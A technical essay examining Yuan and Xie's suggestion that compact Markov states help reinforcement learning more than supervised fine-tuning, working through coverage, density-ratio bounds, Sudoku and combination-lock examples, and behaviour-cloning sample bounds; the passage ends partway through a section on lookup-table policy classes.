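# Why supervised fine-tuning on expert trajectories may need less coverage than reinforcement learning, and when the Markov property matters less

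## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Post-training then adapts the model to particular tasks, mainly through two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability that the model gives to the answers in a fixed set of worked examples. Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model generate answers, scores them, and raises the probability of those that scored well. Developers often run SFT before RL.

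Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, trained small language models on logic puzzles with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL), and varied what the input contained at each move. They suggested that removing old moves from the input matters a great deal for RL and less for SFT, because a model trained with RL has to find good moves by trying them, while one trained with SFT gets them from examples. The suggestion takes up only a few sentences of an appendix, but it relies on two ideas with a long technical history, Markov states and coverage, which a Sudoku can illustrate.

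### One puzzle, two ways to train on it

Yuan and Xie trained a model on 9×9 Sudoku puzzles with six blanks. At each move, the model receives a prompt describing the puzzle and outputs a row, a column and a number to fill one cell. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action for a given input, and here the model is the policy. A trajectory is the sequence of boards and moves in one complete run through the puzzle. The horizon, H, is the number of decisions in the run. Each move counts as one decision, even though the model writes several tokens to express it, so H is six if each move fills one blank. The reward is a number that measures how well the run went. In these puzzles it is given only at the end, 1 for a solved grid and 0 for anything else, so a run that went wrong at the third move gets the same 0 as one that went wrong at the sixth.

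SFT requires someone to supply trajectories that solve the puzzle. Each trajectory yields six training pairs of an input x and a correct move y, and training minimises the average of −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the policy gives to that move. The model does not have to generate its own moves during training. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that this method closely resembles behaviour cloning, the older practice of training a controller to copy an expert's recorded actions.

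RL maximises the average reward r(x, y) when the policy itself generates y. Yuan and Xie used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common RL algorithm. The model attempts the same puzzle several times (eight in their case), and GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the others in the group. It then makes the moves in the better attempts more probable and those in the worse attempts less probable, without training a separate network to estimate how promising a position is.

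If all eight attempts fail, they all get the same reward, so comparing them doesn't show which way to change the model. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes the same problem with REINFORCE, the simpler algorithm GRPO is based on: with rewards of 0 and 1, its estimated gradient is zero unless the batch contains a correct response.

SFT and RL therefore differ in two ways, which *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) separates. The first is the source of the training inputs, which are situations from a dataset in SFT and situations the current model reaches in RL. The second is the training signal, which is a correct answer at every step in SFT and a reward in RL. Yuan and Xie's explanation is about exploration and coverage, which relate to the source of the inputs. The difference in signal could also be part of the reason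 SFT may need less coverage.

### A list of moves can be a Markov state too

A description of the present is a Markov state if the future can be predicted from it as well as from the entire past. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the condition as

P(next state, reward | whole history, action) = P(next state, reward | current state, action).

A Sudoku board satisfies the Markov property. The current grid is enough to work out what the board will look like after a 5 goes into the top row, or whether the puzzle can still be solved, regardless of the order in which the earlier cells were filled. The textbook's example of a failure is a robot that has only its current camera image. The robot could be moving at different velocities when it captures the same image, so the same action can lead to different places.

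The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes the standard set-up for language models, in which the state is the raw sequence of tokens so far. *RL in Name Only* (2025) describes the same set-up. For the Sudoku, this means the state contains the starting board and a list of the moves made since, but not the current board.

A prompt that gives the starting board and every move so far is still a Markov state, because each Sudoku move has a fixed effect and replaying the moves produces the current board. More generally, if the next state is always a function of the present state and action, s_{h+1} = P(s_h, a_h), then applying P repeatedly to s_1 and the actions a_1, …, a_{h−1} recovers s_h. Yuan and Xie assume fixed effects of this kind throughout their theory. If moves had random effects, the list of moves would not be enough, and the history would also have to include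 their outcomes.

The general point is old. Murphy (2025) notes in a footnote to *Reinforcement Learning* that assuming a Markov process loses no generality, because one can always enlarge the state to include the entire past. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) makes the same point about agents that use a search tool, which typically treat their full history as the state, and that history has the Markov property.

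In chess, the current board is enough to play well. The complete history is always enough too, but Hutter's *Feature Markov Decision Processes* (2008) calls it "not very useful" because a rule defined over whole histories is so hard to learn. The later *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) describes a more severe difficulty. No history ever repeats, so a learner that relies on counting its visits to each state never visits the same state twice.

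Hutter considered an agent that lives one long life and cannot restart. A puzzle can be restarted, and short histories do recur, but far less often than boards. With six blanks and only correct entries, 20 different boards are possible after three moves, and each can be reached by six different histories, for a total of 120. Over the whole puzzle there are 64 boards and 1,957 histories. Every completely filled grid can be reached by 720 histories, one for each order of filling the cells. A learner that treats histories leading to the same board as separate cases has to learn that they should be continued in the same way.

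The current board is a compact state, meaning a Markov state that gives many different histories the same description. Yuan and Xie require that any two histories with the same state also have the same probabilities of what happens next and what reward follows, so a short description is not always a compact state. For example, "three cells filled" describes many histories but is useless for choosing the fourth move. Yuan and Xie raise this objection against methods that merely summarise a long context. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) also questions the habit of using the full history as the state, and it sets a more practical standard by requiring the compact version to preserve the competence of a chosen reference agent.

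### Three inputs, and what "the Markov property" means here

Yuan and Xie compared three kinds of model, which differ in what the prompt contains. Before the third move the inputs look like this:

| Model | Input before the third move | Includes the current board? | Leaves out the history? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-sequence | Starting board, move 1, move 2 | No | No |
| State-action-sequence | Starting board, move 1, board after move 1, move 2, current board | Yes | No |
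| Markov | Current board | Yes | Yes |

An action-sequence model has all the information it needs but must infer the current board. Comparing it with a state-action-sequence model therefore measures the benefit of writing out the board. Comparing a state-action-sequence model with a Markov model measures the benefit of removing the history when the board is given. Comparing action-sequence and Markov models directly changes both factors at once, so it does not separate their effects.

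Yuan and Xie attribute the gain from removing the history to "the Markov property". The phrase can mislead because all three inputs are Markov states by the textbook definition, and the state-action-sequence input contains the same board that the Markov model uses. Yuan and Xie call the state-action-sequence model non-Markovian because its policy may still depend on how the board was reached. So when they write that the Markov property matters less under SFT, they mostly mean that leaving out the history matters less. They do not claim that SFT gains nothing from having the current board in the input.

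### Data coverage and model coverage

"Coverage" has two meanings in this literature, and the explanation draws on both.

Data coverage is the extent to which the training data include the situations a good policy would meet. It is usually measured by a density ratio, which is how often the target policy reaches a situation divided by how often the data-collecting policy reaches it. If the target policy reaches a certain board in half of its runs and the data-collecting policy reaches it in one run out of a hundred, the ratio is 50. A large ratio means there is little data where it is most needed. The ratio also depends on what counts as a situation. A training set may contain a particular half-filled board many times but lack most of the move orders that lead to it, so coverage can be better when a situation is defined by a compact state, such as the board alone, than by the full move history.

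Model coverage is how much probability a model already gives to good responses. If a model solves a certain Sudoku in one attempt out of 200, it needs 200 attempts on average to solve it. Huang and colleagues define their measure as this expected number of attempts, averaged over prompts, so a smaller value means better coverage. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) uses the probability itself, where larger is better, and describes it as necessary and sufficient for post-training to succeed. In GRPO, a group of eight attempts at this Sudoku contains no success about 96% of the time, so nearly all the computation spent on the puzzle teaches the model nothing about how to solve it.

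Under RL the two kinds of coverage are linked because the model collects its own data. A model that rarely finds a solution rarely has one to learn from. SFT removes this link because an expert has already found the solutions, so a model can train on solutions it would never have found itself. I think this explains most of the intuitive appeal of Yuan and Xie's explanation.

SFT may need less coverage than reinforcement learning, but it still needs some. A model trained on an expert's runs may still make a mistake when it works alone and reach a board that the expert never produced. Jiang and colleagues list this mismatch and the compounding errors that follow among the standard weaknesses of SFT.

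### The claim and its three parts

Yuan and Xie offer the explanation in Appendix C.5 of their paper to account for why, in their puzzle scores, the advantage of Markov models over state-action-sequence models shrank or became unclear when they trained with SFT alone. They argue that RL "requires expansive coverage to reliably explore", whereas SFT maximizes likelihood on fixed offline trajectories. SFT therefore doesn't need the large reduction in sample complexity (the amount of training experience a method needs to reach a given level of performance) that a compact state brings. They conclude that the Markov property is "less critical in supervised settings".

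That is an argument in words. The formal results in the same paper concern RL-style policy optimisation and contain no matching bound for SFT. The argument has three parts, which can stand or fall separately:

1. SFT needs less coverage than RL.
2. A compact state is valuable chiefly because it lowers the coverage needed.
3. A compact state is therefore worth less under SFT.

The most direct evidence on whether SFT needs less coverage comes from mathematical bounds on how the experience each method requires grows with the horizon and the density ratio. Experiments can test the same thing by varying how many different situations the demonstrations contain, or by giving both methods the same data. The answer may well depend on the kind of coverage, because an expert's dataset gives the model solutions it would otherwise have to find, but may not include examples of how to recover from the model's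 own mistakes.

Coverage may not be the main reason compact states help, and several of the other explanations come from Yuan and Xie's own paper. A model given a written-out board doesn't have to reconstruct it. The written-out board may also make it easier to credit a reward to the right move. Removing the history may remove accidental correlations that would mislead the model, and it may help the model treat new histories like familiar ones. This last benefit is related to coverage but distinct from it, because a supervised learner also has to generalise from the histories in its dataset to others. Formal bounds can show that a compact state lowers the coverage requirement, but only experiments can show how much of the practical gain comes from that. Yuan and Xie tried one useful design, which replaces the single reward at the end with an exact verdict on every move. If a compact state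 still helps there, the scarcity of rewarded runs cannot be the only reason it helps.

To test the conclusion about SFT, one can train the same three kinds of model with both SFT and RL and see whether removing the history helps less under SFT. Even if it does, coverage may not be the reason, because SFT supplies a correct move at every step, and that dense signal might shrink the gap whatever the coverage. Methods that combine features of SFT and RL can help separate the two explanations. In on-policy distillation, for instance, which Nie places between SFT and RL, the model being trained generates the situations and a teacher model supplies the answers, so the model learns from its own situations without waiting for a reward.

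## Theory: why reinforcement learning pays for coverage

Yuan and Xie first argue that RL needs wide coverage because a model's shortfall depends on how it would play in the situations a good policy reaches, but under RL it learns only from the situations it reaches itself. A short derivation expresses this mismatch as a density ratio and shows where the choice between boards and move histories matters. The choice makes a large difference in one small example below and none in another.

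### From the target's runs to the learner's runs

Let J(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π over one run. V^π(x) is the expected reward from situation x onwards when π chooses every move, and Q^π(x, a) is the same quantity when the next move is a and π chooses the rest. The advantage, A^π(x, a) = Q^π(x, a) − V^π(x), is the change in expected reward from playing a instead of letting π choose the next move. Suppose a model solves a Sudoku puzzle 40% of the time from a certain board. A correct entry that raises this to 50% has an advantage of 0.1, and a wrong entry that makes the puzzle unsolvable has an advantage of −0.4.

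Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved a lemma that expresses the gap between any two policies through these advantages. For runs of H steps it reads

J(π\*) − J(π) = Σ_h E_π\*[A^π(x_h, a_h)].

Here π\* is the target, an optimal policy, and π is the learner. The sum is over the steps h = 1, …, H, and E_π\* is the average over trajectories generated by π\*.

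The proof tracks a total as the target plays. After each move, the total is the reward so far plus V^π of the current situation, which is the expected remaining reward if the learner took over there. Before the first move, the total averages J(π). After the last move, no reward remains, so the total is the run's actual reward, which averages J(π\*). Each move changes the total, on average, by its advantage, so the expected sum of the advantages is J(π\*) − J(π). The course note *Performance Difference Lemma* reaches the same result by recursion, one step at a time.

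This sum averages the learner's advantages over the situations the target reaches, which Kakade and Langford call a "measure mismatch". A practical algorithm replaces the true advantages with estimates, Â, fitted to the learner's own runs. These estimates can be accurate on average over those runs but badly wrong in a situation the learner seldom reaches.

To see how much that can cost, write z for a situation together with the move made in it, d\*(z) for the probability that the target produces z at step h, and d_t(z) for the same probability under the learner in training round t. Let Δ(z) be the error in the estimated advantage, A − Â. The error that matters is the average of Δ over the target's runs:

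Σ_z d\*(z)Δ(z) = Σ_z d_t(z) · [d\*(z)/d_t(z)] · Δ(z) ≤ √E_t[(d\*/d_t)²] · √E_t[Δ²].

The equality comes from multiplying and dividing by d_t, which introduces the density ratio. The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. E_t averages over the learner's runs. The learner can measure the last factor and reduce it with more data. The factor before it accounts for having collected that data with the wrong policy.

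If the target makes a certain move in every run and the learner makes it in one run out of 100, the density ratio is 100. If the learner's mean squared error is 0.0001, its typical error is 0.01. But if all of that error comes from the rare move, the squared error there is 0.01 and the actual error is 0.1, ten times the typical error. This factor of ten is the square root of the density ratio. In general, when the target always follows a single path, the error on that path can be larger than the learner's typical error by a factor of up to the square root of the density ratio along it. If the learner never makes the move, the ratio is infinite and the inequality gives no bound on the error.

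### The two bounds

Yuan and Xie carry out this argument twice, once for each kind of input. Their Proposition 1 covers a model that sees the starting state and the list of moves:

J(π\*) − max_t J(π_t) ≤ H·ε_opt + H·√C_hist·ε_stat.

The left side is the shortfall of the best policy from the T training rounds. The optimisation error, ε_opt, is the estimated advantage per step that the updates have not exploited. Yuan and Xie argue that it shrinks like 1/√T for algorithms in the style of PPO, a standard RL method that limits the size of each update. The statistical error, ε_stat, bounds the root-mean-square error of the advantage estimates over the learner's own runs. C_hist is the largest value, over all rounds and steps, of the mean squared density ratio E_t[(d\*/d_t)²], where z is the starting state and every move up to and including step h.

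Proposition 2 covers a model that sees only a current state, which a separate learned model keeps up to date:

J(π\*) − max_t J(π_t) ≤ H·ε_opt + H·√C_state·ε_stat + 2H³·ε_P.

C_state is defined like C_hist, except that z is now the current state and move. The new term accounts for errors in the state tracker, where ε_P bounds the probability that the tracker gets the next state wrong after one move. Over a run of H moves, the tracked state is wrong with probability at most H·ε_P. The proof allows a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, so an advantage lies between −H and H, and evaluating it at the wrong state can change it by up to 2H. Multiplying this maximum change by the error probability and summing over H steps gives 2H³·ε_P.

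With six moves, that is 432·ε_P, or 0.43 for a tracker that errs once in a thousand updates. This figure is pessimistic for a puzzle whose total reward is at most 1. Advantages then lie between −1 and 1, so the same reasoning gives 2H²·ε_P, or about 0.07. Yuan and Xie present the extra term as worth accepting because it grows only as a power of H, while the history ratio can grow as fast as |A|^H, where |A| is the number of available moves.

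The largest value over all rounds matters because coverage can get worse during training. Kakade and Langford give a two-state example in which the learner starts with decent coverage, spending 20% of its time in the second state, which has the better reward. Ordinary gradient ascent first improves its play in the other state, which makes it stay there. Its time in the second state drops as low as one part in ten million, and progress stalls on a long plateau.

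For a fixed pair of policies, C_state cannot exceed C_hist when moves have fixed effects. The density ratio of a board is a weighted average of the ratios of the histories that lead to it, and the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. C_state is therefore smaller than C_hist only if some histories that lead to the same board have different ratios, which happens when the target and the learner divide their probability differently among the routes to that board. If only one route leads to each state, C_state equals C_hist.

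### Six blanks

In the Sudoku with six blanks, suppose the target fills the cells in one fixed order, such as top left to bottom right, while the learner always enters a correct number but picks a blank cell at random. The learner matches the target's whole history through step h with probability 1/(6·5·…·(7−h)). The history ratio is therefore the product 6·5·…·(7−h), which reaches 6! = 720 at the last step.

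A learner can reach the target's board without filling the cells in the target's order. After h−1 moves, the learner is equally likely to be at any of C(6, h−1) boards, where C(6, h−1) is the number of ways to choose h−1 cells out of six. It then picks the target's next cell with probability 1/(7−h), so the ratio for the board and the move is C(6, h−1)·(7−h).

| Step h | History ratio | Board-and-move ratio | Orders leading to the board |
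|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| 3 | 120 | 60 | 2 |
| 4 | 360 | 60 | 6 |
| 5 | 720 | 30 | 24 |
| 6 | 720 | 6 | 120 |

The last column is the first ratio divided by the second. The whole reduction comes from different orders leading to the same board. Because the target follows one path, the factors in the bounds are the square roots of the largest entries, √720 ≈ 26.8 for histories and √60 ≈ 7.7 for boards. If the squared error of the advantage estimates is inversely proportional to the amount of data, the history learner needs twelve times as much data for the same guarantee.

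With ten blanks, the number in Yuan and Xie's harder test puzzles, the gap widens: the history ratio reaches 3,628,800 and the board ratio 1,260. But the board ratio still grows exponentially, roughly doubling with each extra blank, because n blanks allow 2^n partly filled boards. Yuan and Xie promise an exponential reduction if the task has a compact state structure, for instance one polynomial in H. Sudoku boards don't fit that example, even though they are far more compact than histories.

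The choice of target matters even more. The learner in this example enters only correct numbers, so it solves every puzzle and its true shortfall is zero. The ratio of 720 measures how its move order differs from the target's, which has no effect on the reward. A target that also picked cells at random would be just as optimal and would make both ratios 1.

Suppose, more realistically, that each entry is correct with probability one half and the model cannot undo a wrong one. Against the fixed-order target, the largest history ratio rises to 46,080 and the largest board ratio to 960. Against the random-order target, both are 2⁶ = 64. So using boards reduces the part of the ratio that comes from matching an arbitrary order, but not the factor of 64 that comes from needing six correct entries in a row. Since the propositions hold for any optimal target that satisfies their assumptions, we can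 use the random-order target, whose smaller ratios give a tighter guarantee. With that target, the theory predicts no advantage for boards in this puzzle.

### The combination lock

Yuan and Xie use a different example, a combination lock with ten states in a row. In each state, the correct action moves the agent forward and the only other action sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 except the one that reaches the goal, which gives 0 and ends the episode.

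Two small neural networks were trained with deep Q-learning, in which a network learns to predict Q for each action and the agent mostly takes the action with the higher prediction. The network that saw the current state learned the combination within 30,000 steps, while the one that saw the list of past actions had not reached the goal after 800,000.

Yuan and Xie illustrate the difference with a drawing of a tree and a chain. Histories form the tree, which branches at every action, so their number grows like 2^H, and the drawing labels them as needing exponential coverage. States form the chain, which has length H, and are labeled as needing only linear coverage. The counts support this, since there are 1,023 possible histories of zero to nine actions but only ten states.

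The bounds in the propositions, however, contain density ratios, and in this example the history ratio and the state ratio are equal. A learner that acts uniformly at random produces the ten correct actions in order with probability 1/2¹⁰, so the history ratio at step ten is 1,024. The state ratio is also 1,024, because the learner can be in the tenth state at step ten only if its first nine choices were all correct, and it must then choose correctly again. Both bounds therefore contain the factor √1,024 = 32.

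This result holds for any learner policy, not just random play. The learner is in the same state as the target at a given step only if all its earlier actions were correct, so the two ratios agree at every step and in every round of training. Proposition 2 then guarantees no more than Proposition 1, and slightly less if the tracker makes errors. Letting the agent play on after a reset helps little, because most of the chain's few states are still hard to reach. A random player spends only about one step in a thousand in the tenth state.

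Kakade and Langford had already described a chain like this, in which the learner sees its exact position. Two of the three actions move it left and one moves it right, towards the goal. Under random play, the learner takes an expected 3(2ⁿ − n − 1) steps to reach the goal, or about 10¹⁵ for n = 50. Having a compact, visible state does not by itself shorten this wait, and any sensible estimate of the policy gradient is zero until the learner arrives.

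The difference between Yuan and Xie's two agents therefore needs another explanation, and the most obvious is that the state reveals progress. An agent that sees itself arrive in the third state knows that its last action was correct. An agent that sees only its own actions can't tell, because the cost is 1 whether it advanced or went back. It also can't work out its position from its actions without knowing which ones are correct, which is what it has to learn. (In Sudoku, by contrast, the moves alone determine the board.) A systematic searcher that sees the state needs at most 65 steps to open the lock, testing one new action each time at the furthest state it has reached. Without the state, it may have to try all 1,024 combinations, which could take up to 10,240 steps. The compact state gives an exponential saving by directing the search, but a ratio computed for a given policy does not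 measure that effect.

The reward may have supplied some of that direction. In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons (1996) studied tasks in which an agent must find a goal in an unknown state space. Earlier work had concluded that RL without prior knowledge had at least exponential complexity on such tasks unless the algorithm was augmented. They proved that Q-learning becomes tractable if each action carries a penalty or if the initial values are suitably chosen. When actions are penalized and all values start at zero, each attempt lowers the value of the action just tried. An untried action then has the higher value next time, so the agent explores systematically without an added exploration mechanism.

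The lock uses this kind of penalty. With ten states and two actions, the learner has only 20 values to lower, and what it learns in a state stays useful every time it returns there. If it learns from histories instead, it has 2,046 values, and a new sequence of actions leads to histories whose values it has not yet lowered. Koenig and Simmons likewise found that the complexity depends on properties of the state space. Their analysis does not apply directly to Yuan and Xie's neural networks, where changing one prediction affects others, but it makes the penalty a plausible contributor.

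Even so, the size of the search cannot explain why the agent failed for 800,000 steps. Brute force would have finished in 10,240 steps, and purely random play in ten-step attempts would have opened the lock about 78 times. Part of the cause must be how the network learned from histories, or how little the agent explored once its predictions had settled. Deep Q-learning is also not the kind of policy optimisation that the propositions describe. The experiment shows that giving an agent the state can make a large practical difference, but it does not establish whether coverage, as the propositions define it, was responsible. An imitator given one demonstration of the ten actions would not need to search.

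### A lower bound on the search

Propositions 1 and 2 are upper bounds, so they only limit how large the shortfall can be. Showing that RL must depend on coverage requires a lower bound, and Yuan and Xie use one from *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025).

In that paper, a model produces a complete response y to a prompt x and receives a reward of at most R_max. Training starts from a base model π_ref and maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model, a standard measure of how far the new model has moved. The best policy for this objective, π\*_β, multiplies the base model's probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The coverage coefficient C_cov is the largest value of the density ratio π\*_β(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) over whole responses. It never exceeds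 exp(R_max/β), because the exponential factor cannot raise any probability by more than that.

Foster and colleagues count how many responses an algorithm has to sample. With rewards scaled so that R_max = 1, they prove that on the hardest problems the number is at least of the order of

min{C_cov, e^(1/(2β))}

unless the algorithm asks for the reward of a sizeable fraction of all possible responses. Their construction hides one good response to which the base model gives very little probability. An algorithm can keep sampling from the base model until the response turns up, which takes about C_cov attempts. Or it can search through the adjustable parameters for a model that favours the response, and the cost of that search is exponential in the number of parameters. The lock fits the first description: if the base model picks actions at random and β is small, C_cov is close to 1,024.

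The theorem depends on several assumptions. The policies are linear softmax models, in which training adjusts one vector of weights on fixed features of the response, roughly like freezing all of a language model except its last layer. The algorithm can obtain responses only by sampling them, and it learns a response's features only after sampling it. The number of weights must be large compared with 1/β. The bound is also a worst case over a class of problems, so a particular task can be much easier.

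It is also a bound on computation, and Foster and colleagues stress that data efficiency does not require coverage. An earlier algorithm, XPO, adds an exploration bonus to its training objective. The number of rewards it needs depends on the number of weights and the desired accuracy, regardless of the base model's coverage, but nobody knows how to run it efficiently. Foster and colleagues' own algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many responses from the base model but obtains rewards only for those whose features differ enough from those of earlier responses. Poor coverage therefore increases the number of responses it must draw, but not the number of rewards it needs.

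Common RL methods don't have this advantage. OnlineDPO, which samples responses from the current model and scores all of them, can need at least min{C_cov, exp(R_max/β)} reward evaluations. GRPO also scores every response it samples, so each wasted sample also wastes a reward evaluation.

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, changed how GRPO explores and left the history in place. They added a bonus to each answer's reward, which was larger the more the model's internal activations on that answer differed from those on the other answers in the group. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way solved as many AIME 2024 competition mathematics problems with 80 attempts per problem as the same model trained with ordinary GRPO solved with 256. So part of RL's difficulty with coverage comes from GRPO's passive exploration, and an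 algorithm can reduce that difficulty without a compact state.

Foster and colleagues also analyze algorithms that can return to any partial response and continue from there. If a token-by-token linear softmax model can represent the best policy, the number of samples such an algorithm needs depends on the largest density ratio for a *single token*, given the tokens before it. That ratio can be 2 when the ratio for the whole response is 2^H. The policies in this theorem avoid the exponential sample requirement even though their state is the full history, meaning the prompt and every earlier token.

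The second assumption is a strong one. If a lock's only feedback is whether it opened, returning to earlier positions would never help, because nothing distinguishes a good partial combination from a bad one. The features have to provide that information, and when they do, the history is not an obstacle.

This weakens one of Yuan and Xie's stronger claims, that Markov states avoid the bottleneck in the lower bound because they require coverage of states rather than histories. Yuan and Xie compare a lower bound on computation in one setting with an upper bound on shortfall in another, and in the ten-step lock, switching to states doesn't reduce the coverage requirement. A compact state can make coverage easier to achieve, as it does for the Sudoku learner with a fixed-order target, but no theorem in either paper shows that it generally removes the exponential term.

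Kakade and Langford's more direct remedy was to change where the runs begin. If training starts from a broad distribution of states μ, the bound depends on the mismatch d\*/μ and not on which states the learner's own policy tends to visit. They suggest choosing μ using prior knowledge of the states that an optimal policy tends to visit, and expert trajectories provide that knowledge.

### What the bounds leave out

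A larger upper bound doesn't prove that a history-based learner does worse. Proposition 1 limits how badly such a learner can do, but it may do much better, as the Sudoku player with a ratio of 720 and a perfect score does. Proving that histories are worse would require a lower bound for history-based learning that exceeds the upper bound for state-based learning on the same task, which Yuan and Xie do not give.

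Both propositions also use the same symbol, ε_stat, for the error of the advantage estimates. They take that error as given, but the number of runs needed to reach it may differ greatly between the two inputs. Runs that reach the same board position by different routes can be pooled to estimate its advantages, unless each history is recorded separately. This could favour compact states even where the density ratios agree, as they do in the lock, but neither proposition derives this effect.

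The theory also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, which further narrows the range of tasks it applies to. This assumption fits Sudoku, and Yuan and Xie argue that it also fits code editing and mathematical proofs. It doesn't fit an agent whose web search returns different pages on different days.

Generalisation is the hardest thing to capture. The Cauchy–Schwarz step allows for the worst case, in which all of the learner's error falls on histories it seldom visits. That is realistic for a table with one entry per history. But a pretrained network may well treat two histories alike from the start if they differ only in the order in which the same two cells were filled. Its error on the unfamiliar order then need not be larger than on the familiar one, and the history ratio is too pessimistic. The network may also treat the two histories differently,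 and experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

RL theory also has this difficulty outside language models. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL* (2023) observes that theory predicts exponential worst-case complexity for random exploration, yet deep RL in practice often explores at random and still works. The paper adds that complex function approximators such as neural networks are hard to incorporate into the theory, and that the algorithms with the best guarantees work only in highly structured environments with simple function classes.

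## Theory: why imitating expert trajectories needs less coverage

An RL learner needs coverage because it collects data with its own policy but must make accurate estimates along the trajectories of a better one. An imitator's data come from the expert it copies, so the density ratio between target and data is 1. However, the imitator trains on situations the expert reached and must then act in the situations its own actions lead to. A 2024 analysis attributed much of the data requirement that older theory predicted for imitation on long tasks to counting mistakes one step at a time.

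### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell gave the standard argument in 2010. Suppose the learner would choose differently from the expert at a fraction ε of the steps in the expert's runs. Over H steps, the chance of at least one wrong move is at most Hε. A wrong move may take the learner to a state that no demonstration covers, and in the worst case the learner then loses all the reward the run could have given. If R is the largest possible total reward, the learner's expected reward is at most R·H·ε below the expert's. When the maximum reward per step is 1, R equals H and the bound becomes H²ε.

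Suppose the learner picks its policy from a finite set Π that contains the expert's policy. With n demonstrations, a standard result for classification shows that ε is at most of order log(|Π|/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ, where |Π| is the number of policies in the set. Combining the two steps gives a shortfall of at most order RH·log(|Π|/δ)/n.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that neither step can be improved on its own, but the two worst cases are different. Suppose a learner makes mistakes in one run out of 100. If it is wrong at every step of that run, ε is 0.01, and Hε overstates the chance of a run with a mistake by a factor of H. If it makes only one mistake in that run, Hε is accurate, but ε is just 0.01/H, far below the classification result's bound. In both cases, a few hundred demonstrations would almost certainly expose the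 problem, because one run in 100 contains a mistake.

### Counting runs instead of steps

The improved argument is short when the expert and all the policies in Π are deterministic. Consider a policy that departs from the expert at some point in a fraction ρ of the expert's runs. It matches all n demonstrations with probability (1 − ρ)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−ρn). Since Π contains |Π| policies, the chance that any policy this bad matches all the data is at most |Π|·e^(−ρn), and this equals δ when ρ = log(|Π|/δ)/n. So with probability at least 1 − δ, a learner that reproduces every demonstration departs from the expert in at most that fraction of runs. Each departure costs at most R, which gives

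shortfall ≤ R·log(|Π|/δ)/n.

The bound does not depend on the horizon. With a million policies, 1,000 demonstrations, δ = 0.05 and a single reward of 1 for success, the shortfall is at most 1.7 percentage points, whether the task takes six moves or 600.

This version requires the learner to fit the demonstrations exactly. If training leaves a small average error per step, the factor of H can return. The main theorem of Foster, Block and Misra, which concerns the SFT loss, also covers imperfect training and random learners. Its proof has four steps.

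First, the probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's move probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities don't depend on the policy, so minimising the SFT loss selects the policy under which the demonstrated trajectories, taken whole, are most probable. SFT is therefore maximum-likelihood estimation of the expert's distribution over complete runs. Write π_E for the expert, π̂ for the learner, and P with a subscript for the distribution of runs that each produces. Classical statistics gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

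D²(P_π̂, P_πE) ≤ 2·log(|Π|/δ)/n.

Here D² is the squared Hellinger distance between two distributions P and Q, which is the sum of (√P − √Q)² over all trajectories. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when they have no trajectories in common.

The second step uses this distance to bound the probability of disagreement. We write ρ(π ‖ π′) for the probability that, in a run where π chooses the actions, π′ would have chosen differently at least once. If the expert is deterministic, ρ(π̂ ‖ π_E) is at most 4D².

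Third, it makes no difference which policy plays. The probability that the two never differ is

1 − ρ(π ‖ π′) = Σ_τ [transition probabilities of τ] · Π_h π(a_h | x_h)·π′(a_h | x_h),

where the sum is over trajectories τ and the product is over steps. Swapping π and π′ leaves this expression unchanged. Until the first disagreement, both policies would have reached the same situations, whichever of them was in control. The chance that the learner strays in its own runs therefore equals the chance measured on the expert's runs, where the data are. In the RL bounds, moving from one policy's runs to another's multiplied the error by the square root of a density ratio, whereas here the move is free.

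Finally, a run with no disagreement costs nothing and any other costs at most R, so the shortfall is at most R·ρ. With the constants that Foster, Block and Misra use,

J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R·log(2|Π|/δ)/n.

For a puzzle with one reward at the end, the bound depends on H only through any effect H has on |Π|. If every step can earn a reward, R = H and the bound grows linearly with H instead of quadratically. In the paper's control experiments, the shortfall also stayed roughly constant as runs grew from 50 to 500 steps.

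No method can in general do better than linear growth when every step earns a reward. Foster, Block and Misra construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every method has a shortfall of order H/n, including methods that let the learner play and ask the expert what to do in the situations it reaches. DAgger (2011) is one such method, and querying the expert this way had been the usual remedy for the quadratic bound. Querying still has an advantage over plain imitation when each step has a separate policy with no shared parameters, because log|Π| is then a sum over H steps, which brings a factor of H back into the bound for plain imitation. A language model uses the same parameters at every step, so it avoids this extra factor.

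### Where the state comes in

The bound has no density ratio, so the input format can matter only through |Π|. A lookup table that stores one of |A| actions for each of |X| inputs can be filled in |A|^|X| ways, so log|Π| = |X|·log|A|. In Yuan and Xie's combination lock, which has ten positions and two actions, log|Π| is 10·log 2, or about 6.9, for a table indexed by position. A table indexed by action history has 1,023 entries, which raises log|Π| to about 709. For a lock with H steps, log|Π| is H·log 2 with positions and (2^H − 1)·log 2 with histories, so histories seem to carry an exponential penalty in imitation as well.

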